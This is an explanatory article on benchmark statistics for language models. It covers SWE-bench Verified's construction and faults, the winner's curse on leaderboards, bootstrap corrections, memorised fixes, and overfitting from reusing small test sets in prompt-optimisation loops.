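The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub) that the project's developers have since resolved. An agent (a model plus the program that lets it read files and run commands) receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix. After the agent edits the code, hidden tests check that the edit resolves the issue without breaking anything that worked before. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

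The project's developers wrote these tests with their own fix in mind, so the tests can reject a different but correct one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task whose tests pass only if the code gives a warning with exact wording that the issue never mentions. To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers, who reviewed a random 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how unfair the tests were. If any of the three gave a rating of 2 or 3, or reported another major problem, OpenAI dropped the task.

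This removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks and left about 539. OpenAI then kept as many tasks as it could that would take a developer more than an hour, and filled the rest of the 500 places at random. The random selection therefore affected only which 39 or so acceptable tasks were left out.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Agents also did better within individual difficulty levels, which OpenAI takes as evidence that the review removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones. But OpenAI acknowledges that the review probably removed some fair tasks too. If GPT-4o's 16% also holds for the 1,699 reviewed tasks, it solved about 9% of the ones left out.

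No model's answers influenced the review, so the selection causes no regression to the mean and doesn't penalise any model for having been used to select tasks. The review roughly doubled GPT-4o's score, but it changed the order of systems no more than a random draw would have. Li compared 24 systems on the 500 tasks and on all 1,699 reviewed ones, and only 2 of the 276 pairs changed order. Random subsets of 500 tasks gave between 0 and 6 changes.

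However, this is weak evidence about systems with similar scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 24 entries on the leaderboard for the full benchmark range from 0.2% to 52.6%. If Li used the same 24 systems, as seems likely, many pairs had scores too far apart for any reasonable subset to reverse their order.

### A score on 477 of the 500 tasks

Developers sometimes shrink the benchmark further. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.1% for the earlier model o3. A footnote lists 23 tasks that OpenAI left out because they didn't run reliably on its computers, so the scores cover 477 tasks. If the omitted tasks count as failures, GPT-5's score becomes

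0.749 × 477/500 = 71.5%

OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks when it tested GPT-5. The model's score on the full set would be 71.5% if it failed all 23 and 76.1% if it solved them all. The lower figure isn't a fairer estimate, because even correct solutions to these tasks didn't reliably pass on OpenAI's computers. But the 4.6-point range is wide enough to affect a comparison with a rival tested on all 500. OpenAI named the omitted tasks, so anyone who has the rival's result on each task can rescore the rival on the same 477.

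The omission matters much less for the comparison with o3. OpenAI appears to have left out the same tasks for both models, and counting them as failures for both reduces GPT-5's lead only from 5.8 points to 5.5. Either lead is more than two and a half times the standard error of one score. A difference in prompts could matter more, because OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly. OpenAI reports that the same prompt didn't help o3.

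In *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about its own tests, Epoch AI calls such omissions fairly common. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it later fixed the problems and used all 500. Epoch AI leaves out 16. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and only if a model solved every other task and none of those 16. Removing them would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on one official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

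### Neighbours that a paired test can't separate

Anyone can submit an agent to the official leaderboard. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries by September 2025, more than half of them from companies. The maintainers publish each entry's result on every task, so Liu and colleagues could test each entry in the top thirty against the next one down. They used exact McNemar tests, which use only the tasks that exactly one of the two entries solved. They then did the same on three related leaderboards.

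| Leaderboard | Tasks | Entries compared | Gap from first to last | Adjacent pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 30 | 8.8 points | 0 of 29 |
| Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench | 299 | 30 | 21.1 points | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 points | 0 of 11 |
| Full SWE-bench | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 points | 14 of 23 |

The zero for Verified was almost inevitable. Neighbouring entries typically disagree on 61 tasks, and the exact test then requires a split of at least 39 to 22, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 points. The median gap was one task, and at most two of the 29 gaps could have been as large as 17, because the first and thirtieth entries are only 44 tasks apart.

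Comparing every entry in the top thirty with every other gives a fairer picture. The test found a significant difference at the 5% level in 194 of these 435 pairs, and in 41 after correcting for the number of tests. The leaderboard can therefore show that some entries near the top are better than some lower down, but not that the third is better than the fourth.

The leading agents have become hard to separate partly because they solve mostly the same tasks. The top ten all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail another 51, so they differ on the remaining 164. The two leaders are tied at 396 tasks each. Both solve the same 378, and each solves 18 that the other misses.

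Even a clear lead might not come from a better model, because the rest of the agent also affects the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the leaderboard with nine scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and control its steps. It solved 168 tasks with one and 317 with another, a difference of 29.8 percentage points, more than three times the gap between first and thirtieth place. Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, since teams also put different amounts of effort into tuning their agents.

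Adding more tasks of the same kind would be a very slow way to separate neighbours. To make a lead significant, the benchmark would have to grow by a factor of about

1.96² × disagreements / lead²

For a lead of two tasks with 54 disagreements, the factor is 52, which means about 26,000 tasks. At that size, the test would still have only about a 50% chance of reaching significance, because the expected lead would be exactly at the threshold. If the tasks favoured one agent more consistently, so that the disagreements split 60 to 40 instead of nearly evenly, about 900 tasks would be enough to reach the same threshold.

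### Keeping only the tasks on which leaders differ

Liu and colleagues tried dropping the tasks that can't distinguish the leaders, keeping only the 209 that some but not all of the top twenty solved. The gap between the highest and lowest scores in the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, and three adjacent pairs swapped places, but the paired test still found no significant difference within any of the 29 adjacent pairs.

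The percentage gap is wider because the subset has fewer tasks. The difference between the highest and lowest scores fell from 44 tasks to 39, but 44 out of 500 is 8.8% and 39 out of 209 is 18.7%. Using the smaller subset doesn't make the test more sensitive, because the test already ignores tasks that both entries solve or both fail.

The swaps come from the selection, which drops the 250 tasks that every entry in the top twenty solved and the 41 that they all failed. This lowers each of their totals by exactly 250, so their order relative to one another can't change. All three swaps must therefore involve an entry ranked 21st to 30th. Such an entry gains on the top twenty for each of the 250 tasks it failed and loses ground for each of the 41 it solved.

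Li therefore describes scoring models on questions chosen using the same models' results as a form of circular analysis. Choosing questions this way can also keep tasks that separate the models only by luck. Suppose twenty equally good agents each have an independent 95% chance of solving a certain task. The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that the task will be counted as distinguishing between them, even though they are equally good. A rule that kept only tasks on which higher-ranked entries beat lower-ranked ones would be worse, because results on those tasks would reproduce the ranking used to choose them.

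Scoring the agents on new runs would avoid the circularity, and testing on fewer tasks would save money, but neither would make it easier to separate agents that rank close together. Liu and colleagues warn against presenting the wider gap as an improvement.

### How much luck lifts the leader

Xu and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate how much the winner's curse has inflated the leader's score, which comparisons between neighbours on the leaderboard don't show. The bootstrap simulates new benchmarks by repeatedly drawing tasks from the existing one.

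They used a February 2026 copy of the leaderboard with 173 entries. Liu and colleagues analysed 134, apparently because they left out models run in a standard scaffold that the site also ranks separately. The calculation has five steps:

1. Arrange the results in a table with one row per task and one column per entry.
2. Draw 268 of the 500 rows at random, allowing repeats. Drawing whole rows ensures that every entry faces the same tasks.
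3. Score and rank all the entries on the drawn tasks.
4. For each rank, subtract the score that the entry there has on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences for each rank, and multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73.

For example, if an entry with a full score of 78.8% came first in one draw with 81.8%, that draw would contribute 3.0 points to the average for first place. The multiplication in the last step is needed because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

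The draws contain fewer than 500 tasks because some of the observed gaps between entries are due to luck, and full-sized draws would reproduce those gaps too closely. In smaller draws, nearly tied entries trade places more often, as they would on new tasks. Xu and colleagues set the size of each draw by a rule, 500 to the power 0.9, that they fixed before looking at the results.

The estimated inflation for first place on SWE-bench Verified is 1.12 points. Two entries are tied for first, so the correction for each is the average of the estimates for first and second place, 0.90 points, which lowers their score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The third entry's score falls from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the leaders' advantage shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1.

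The same draws show how uncertain the order is. The tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry in 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues report a rank interval that contains at least the middle 80% of its ranks across the draws. The interval runs from first to sixth for both leaders and from first to seventh for the third entry. They add entries to the top tier in list order as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. The tier has thirteen entries, whose intervals all include sixth place.

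The number 13 depends heavily on the method. With intervals that contain 95% of the ranks, the top tier has 24 entries. If tasks from the same software project tend to succeed or fail together, it has only four, though that estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 projects. Liu and colleagues start a new tier at the first entry that differs significantly from the current tier's leader. This puts eight entries in the top tier, or 19 after correcting for multiple tests. None of these groupings shows that the entries within a tier are equally good.

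### Thirteen records in one year

The top score on the leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck had raised the leaders' scores in their copy of the leaderboard by 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 rises were smaller than that. They advise developers to claim a record only if their lead is larger than the estimated inflation.

This is only a rough guide. Luck probably raised each previous record too, so some of the inflation cancels out in the difference between one record and the next. The estimate also comes from the 2026 leaderboard, which had more entries than it did when the early records were set.

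A paired comparison with the previous record holder is a more direct and stricter test. A rise of 0.8 points means solving four more tasks. If the two entries disagreed on about 60 tasks, as neighbours in the top thirty do, the standard error of the lead would be √60, or nearly eight tasks. Most of the 13 rises would then be too small to show that the new record holder was better than the old one, although the rise over the whole year could still be real.

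### Testing the correction

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split the 500 tasks into two random halves, ranked the entries on the first half, and scored them again on the second. They repeated this 200 times and compared the average drop in score between halves with the drop their bootstrap had predicted from the first half alone.

| Rank on the first half | Average fall on the second half | Predicted fall | Remaining error |
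|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 points | 1.79 points | +0.18 points |
| 2 | 0.66 points | 1.38 points | −0.72 points |
| 3 | 0.72 points | 1.24 points | −0.52 points |
| 4 | 1.41 points | 1.16 points | +0.26 points |
| 5 | 1.52 points | 1.08 points | +0.44 points |

The prediction was accurate for first place, but for second place it overcorrected, leaving an error slightly larger than the original. All 200 splits reuse the same 500 tasks, so this difference could be due to chance. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error for first place from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

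Xu and colleagues also generated 100 artificial leaderboards on which they knew each entry's true accuracy. The correction reduced the winner's average overestimate from 1.41 points to 0.21, while a bootstrap with full-sized draws left 0.46. But the correction reduced the typical error of a single winning score, whether too high or too low, only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. Most of the ordinary noise remains, so 78.3% still needs an error bar.

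The mathematical argument assumes that the list of entries is fixed, that tasks are drawn independently from one population, and that entries fall into groups of exactly equal accuracy with clear gaps between them. Real leaderboards meet these conditions only loosely. The independence assumption seems to matter little for the inflation estimate, which stayed between 1.12 and 1.20 points when Xu and colleagues allowed for the 12 projects in two other ways. Draw size matters more, since smaller draws raised the estimate to as much as 1.91 points.

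The method can also correct too much when the leader is truly far ahead. In a simulation of two models with true accuracies of 50% and 60%, the winner's score was barely inflated, but the bootstrap still subtracted about 0.2 points.

More tasks would reduce the inflation directly. Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark of this kind needs about 630 tasks to keep the expected inflation at one point and about 2,500 to keep it at half a point. Even the original SWE-bench, before any review for quality, had slightly fewer than 2,500 tasks.

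### Tests that accept wrong fixes and reject right ones

The bootstrap can account only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. Readers can't tell from the published results whether a team ran its agent several times and submitted the best run. If a task's tests are faulty or a model has memorised the fix, every resample that includes the task repeats the error.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often the tests accept wrong fixes. They used language models to write more tests, partly by inventing plausible but wrong fixes and looking for tests that would catch them. The top thirty agents had produced 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%). The leader at the time fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place, while the second entry fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and took first place. These drops in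 score are more than ten times the bootstrap's correction.

But some of the rejected fixes may be acceptable. In one of their examples, 25 fixes failed because they didn't handle a database password that wasn't stored as text, and developers could disagree about whether the issue required that. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that only the original fix would pass, but they relied on language models for much of that work too.

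OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that required a particular way of writing the fix or checked for features that the issue didn't mention.

The audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is already above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

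### Memorised fixes

Some models do seem to have learned details of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points of its score. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the issue didn't name, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks.

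This shows that memorisation occurs, but not how many points it adds to each model's score. Liu and colleagues looked for a broader effect by checking whether the top ten agents did better on older tasks, which have had longer to enter training data. They found no clear relationship, though age is only a rough sign of exposure. They also cite a study in which models had to name the faulty file from the text of an issue alone. The models were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% of the time on unfamiliar projects.

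A gain on this benchmark could therefore come from better programming, more exposure to the tasks or luck, and error bars account only for luck. If one model remembers more of the fixes than the other, a paired comparison doesn't remove the effect of memorisation either.

### How OpenAI and Epoch AI treat the benchmark now

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still runs it. Also in February 2026, it upgraded its set-up and retested important models. The official leaderboard seems to have stopped receiving new entries. When Liu and colleagues downloaded its results at the end of July 2026, the newest entries dated from 2025.

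OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in several programming languages, until better private tests exist. OpenAI's memorisation check found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. SWE-bench Pro still has the other problems, however. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks in a sample of 150. On the 395 tasks for which Xu and colleagues had complete results, 4 of the 14 entries shared the top tier, and the estimated inflation of the leading score was again about 0.9 points.

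## Small test sets used again and again during development

The winner's curse on a leaderboard comes from comparing many finished entries. A developer working alone can produce the same effect by trying one prompt or model after another on the same small test set and keeping every change that raises the score. The final score then comes from questions that guided development. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this adaptive overfitting.

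### How a loop keeps lucky results

Automated loops make the process easy to study because they record every decision. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* examined loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each loop worked as follows:

1. Score a one-sentence starting instruction on a fixed selection set.
2. Show the model its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, and ask for four rewrites.
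3. Score each rewrite on the selection set.
4. Adopt the best rewrite if it beats the current instruction's score. Otherwise keep the current instruction.
5. Return to the second step, with the same selection set, until 20 rounds are complete.

When the loop adopts the best-scoring rewrite, it tends to pick one that scored well partly by luck. Suppose the selection set has 16 questions, all four rewrites are exactly as good as the current instruction, and each changes the result on 15% of questions. A rewrite's measured gain then has a standard deviation of √(0.15/16), or 9.7 points. In these loops, about half of that variance was specific to each rewrite, and the rest came from chance in the current instruction's score, which affects all four comparisons equally. The specific part has a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and the best of four draws averages 1.03 standard deviations above the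 mean, so the best rewrite would appear to gain about 7 points. With 256 questions, it would appear to gain 1.8.

The loop can also adopt harmful changes. A rewrite that is truly 9.7 points worse has about a one-in-six chance of scoring higher on those 16 questions, and when it does, it looks 5 points better on average. Harmful rewrites were common, as only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

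The loop stores the adopted instruction's lucky score and never retests the instruction on new questions, where regression to the mean would tend to lower that score. With 16 selection questions, after adjusting for how hard they were for the starting instruction, the current instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on other questions by 7.6 points in the first three rounds and by 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 questions, the excess in the last ten rounds was 1.7 points.

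Later rewrites also have to beat the stored score. This may block some real improvements, an effect the researchers call lock-in. Their results fit that explanation but don't isolate it as the cause. Drawing new selection questions every round would prevent a lucky score from carrying over, but in the one setting where they tried it, the loop adopted twice as many rewrites and ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points against 21.3. That comparison used only three seeds.

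### Reported gains and real gains

The main experiment used selection sets of 16, 64 and 256 questions, with eight seeds per setting and hypotheses fixed in advance. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 categories by type of answer), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request) and GSM8K. The researchers measured real gains on 600 questions that the loop never used. The figures below are in percentage points.

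| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy | Real gain, 256 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

On Banking77, when the loops used 16 questions for selection, scores on those questions rose by 12.5 points, but the model did not improve. On TREC, the model did improve, and it improved more with larger selection sets.

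A weak starting instruction leaves plenty of room for real gains, so the researchers also ran the loop on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. With 16 questions, the loop's measured gain on TREC was 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 questions, the measured gain was 6.0 points and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6.

They found the same overstatement in the validation scores of GEPA, a published program for optimising prompts. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. The real gain was no larger with 256 questions, perhaps because the smaller set let GEPA try many more prompts with the same compute. So an inflated validation score doesn't mean the search failed. GEPA's paper reports results on separate test sets, so this finding doesn't count against its published gains.

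Stricter acceptance rules didn't help over whole runs. A one-sided McNemar test at the 5% level requires at least five gains with no losses, which is a 31-point improvement in accuracy on 16 questions. Loops that used this rule seldom accepted a change, and their real gains on TREC were 7 to 12 points smaller than those of loops that kept every apparent improvement.

### Shrinking the gain or auditing it

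A loop can correct its report in two ways. Shrinkage uses only the scores it already has. It multiplies the winning rewrite's lead over the average of its round by

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of true quality among the rewrites and e is the noise specific to each one. If s is 7 points and e is 6.8, the factor is 0.51, so a lead of 10 points counts as about 5. An audit instead scores the starting and current instructions on extra questions that the loop has never used for selection.

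The researchers compared both corrections with the gain on 300 of the held-out questions and took the audit questions from the other 300. The next table gives the average error and the root-mean-square error (the typical size of a single error), both in points. A plus sign on the average error means overstatement.

| Estimate of the gain | 16 selection questions | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | +10.8 / 15.5 | +6.1 / 9.0 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
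| After shrinkage | +0.7 / 10.7 | −0.7 / 7.6 | −1.4 / 5.3 |
| Audit with 16 questions | 0.0 / 10.7 | −0.3 / 11.9 | +0.1 / 12.3 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| Audit with 128 questions | −0.1 / 4.4 | −0.1 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

Shrinkage nearly removes the average error but leaves large errors in individual cases. With 16 questions, it corrected too much on TREC and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K, and the average error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across settings. It compares rewrites only with one another, so it can't correct for the luck they all share through the current instruction.

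The audit has no such bias, and running it with 64 questions takes a tenth of the resources of a loop with 16 selection questions. But its errors imply a standard error of about 5 points at that size, and it would need roughly 270 questions for a 5-point gain to equal two standard errors. For loops with 256 selection questions, even a 128-question audit had a larger typical error than the loop's own slightly biased report.

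If the team in the invented claim had developed its method by repeatedly testing on the same 100 questions, these figures suggest that reuse could have overstated its seven-point gain by 1.8 to 6.1 points, which is about a quarter to almost 90% of the gain.

Held-out questions can also show that a system has learned details of its development tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), an automated search rewrote agents' harnesses, or scaffolds. Scores rose on the tasks used in the search, but on different tasks from the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, they changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points in three settings.

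But an audit can miss overfitting if the same shortcuts also work on its questions. In *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), harnesses evolved on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, did almost as well on held-out tasks as on the tasks used to evolve them, but the paper attributed 89% of the gain to overfitting. Some harnesses contained fixed recipes tailored to how the benchmark builds its tasks, and the most extreme ones no longer called the language model.

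### Sixty questions and 240

In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) found overstatement of a similar size on different tasks. They had the model Qwen3-4B repeatedly edit a prompt for six kinds of generated puzzle, such as long sums and simple geometry. Each run involved 100 decisions about whether to keep an edit, and an edit was kept if it raised the average score on a fixed validation set. The editor's examples of failures came from that set in 20 runs and from separate questions in another 20. The researchers measured the real gain on a test set with 500 questions per category.

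| Validation questions | Failures shown to the editor | Real gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per category (60 in all) | From the validation set | 37.8 points | 6.8 points |
| 10 per category (60 in all) | From separate questions | 42.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 40 per category (240 in all) | From the validation set | 40.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 40 per category (240 in all) | From separate questions | 44.2 points | 1.1 points |

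Hiding the 60 questions from the editor reduced the overstatement by 2.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 4.1). Most of it remained, because choosing among many prompts by their scores on one small set is enough to inflate the winner's score. With 240 questions, the overstatement was indistinguishable from zero. The overstatements with 60 and 240 questions are close to those from the Qwen loops, which were 6.1 points with 64 questions and 1.8 with 256. The overstatement is small beside gains of about 40 points but would be a serious problem for a team reporting a gain of seven.

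Limiting what the search learns can reduce the problem further. Under one of Hamm and Zhang's rules, the search learns only whether the loop accepted each edit and never sees a score. If a loop tests T edits on N questions and accepts at most a of them, then with 95% probability every measured gain is within

√(2 × [a ln(T + 1) + ln(4T/0.05)] / N)

of the true one. For ten acceptances in 100 decisions, keeping this below 5 points takes about 44,000 questions. The guarantee allows for the worst possible case, and Hamm and Zhang call such bounds loose. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (2026) tested a related method, REUSE, on sets of 2,000 and 10,000 questions. Its average overstatement was within one standard error of zero at both sizes. Picking the best of several candidates produced about the same real improvement but a much more exaggerated report.

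### Separating the choice from the report: SIREN

A developer who tries many prompts may want to know how well the whole procedure works, from searching with a given budget to using the resulting prompt on new questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for such questions, called SIREN, which starts after the search has finished.

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the search produced.
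2. Take a pool of questions that the search didn't use and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on one half, and give better-scoring prompts more weight.
4. Score the prompts on the other half and average the results using those weights.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the estimates.

Within each split, SIREN uses separate questions to choose a prompt and to measure its accuracy. It computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap that randomly varies how much each question counts. This accounts for the ways a question can affect the estimate, through both the choice of weights and the final score.

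The weights matter when candidates are nearly tied. If the rule takes the highest-scoring prompt, one or two answers can switch the winner and make the estimate jump, whereas ordinary bootstrap theory assumes that small changes in the data cause small changes in the estimate. In a simulation with two candidates and 500 questions, 95% intervals for the winner-takes-all rule contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time when the candidates were close. With gradual weights, the intervals contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

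The gradual weights also change what SIREN estimates. In the main experiments, a prompt's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its accuracy, expressed as a fraction. Two prompts with accuracies of 40% and 30% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The estimate is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, but a developer who deploys only the best prompt needs that prompt's accuracy.

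This also affects the paper's evidence for the winner's curse. On MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, with prompts from a random search, the simple method of choosing and scoring the best prompt on the same questions gave results 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value on average. Choosing on one half of the questions and scoring on the other avoids that reuse within a split, but still gave results 2.3 points above the reference value. Most of the 3.1 points therefore reflects the difference between the best prompt and an average of prompts. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the simple method and 0.24 for SIREN. SIREN's separate question pool is a sound precaution, but the paper's main results overstate how much luck inflated the simple method's scores.

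### Resampling the same 153 people

Resampling a small dataset doesn't provide the evidence that more data would. In *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths*, Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026) describe learning this in a public competition to assess suicide risk from online posts. They had 1,635 labelled posts by 153 people. To test 31 standard techniques, they compared systems on many random selections of those people. One change produced an average gain whose confidence interval excluded zero, but when they submitted it, their leaderboard score fell by 0.0261 on a scale from 0 to 1.

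The interval was too narrow because the selections overlapped. The difference between two systems varied from one selection to another with a standard deviation of about 0.007. Treating 50 selections as independent would give a 95% margin of 1.96 × 0.007/√50, or 0.002. Adding selections would shrink the margin further, even though the data still came from the same 153 people. Two standard deviations, or 0.014, is a more realistic margin.

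The fall doesn't prove that the change was harmful, since the leaderboard used posts by only 36 people. On a similar set of 32, Shelat and colleagues couldn't distinguish differences of up to 0.056 from chance.

They now accept a change if it wins on at least 80% of the selections, or 90% if they chose it from many candidates. This rule avoids using an interval that shrinks with every new selection, but it isn't strict. If the differences are roughly normal and their spread is a fair estimate of the standard error, winning on 80% of selections corresponds to an average gain of only 0.84 standard errors. They also estimate that choosing the best of eight equally good changes inflates its apparent gain by up to 0.014, though the exact average for eight independent changes would be 0.010.

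### Why large test sets have held up better

In theory, repeated use could have made the most popular test sets in machine learning useless years ago. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), if researchers fix k models before seeing any scores, the possible overstatement grows as √((ln k)/n) for a test set with n items. If each new model can depend on earlier scores, *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives a rate of √(k/n). Ignoring constants, 100 dependent attempts could overstate accuracy by about 4.5 points on 50,000 items, while on 100 items the formula sets no limit.

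In practice, the damage has been much smaller. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's test set of 50,000 pictures. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell, but the models that did best on the old sets also did best on the new ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes the overfitting they found as "limited to non-existent". *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes most of the fall in accuracy to differences between the old and new pictures. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a study of about a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, which had fresh test data from the same source, also found little overfitting.

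The size of a test set partly determines how much reuse inflates the best score. If 20 equally good models each have a true accuracy of 54% and make independent mistakes, the best score will on average be about 0.4 points too high on 50,000 questions and 9 points too high on 100. The inflation is smaller when the models are similar, because they make many of the same mistakes and their scores differ less by chance. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that overfitting is harder when each item has many possible labels, as in ImageNet.

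Small tests of language models lack the size that helps protect large test sets from overfitting, and automated loops can make hundreds of attempts. Rewriting a prompt can also change many answers at once. The reassuring results from image recognition are therefore weak evidence about a loop that makes 80 attempts on 16 questions.

Fregonara and colleagues tested the effect of reusing a test set by training 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. They chose each model's settings on either a validation set or the test set. Choosing settings on the test set inflated scores on all five tasks, but usually by less than other sources of noise. The effect appeared after at most three attempts on the four smaller datasets and after about 15 on CIFAR-10, the largest.

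The models' ranking barely changed when all of them had been tuned on the test set, because they all had the same advantage. Fregonara and colleagues therefore consider such comparisons reasonable if the researchers disclose the tuning, but unfair if only one model was tuned that way. The team behind the invented claim would be making that unfair comparison if it had refined its new method on the 100 questions but left the old method's prompt unchanged.
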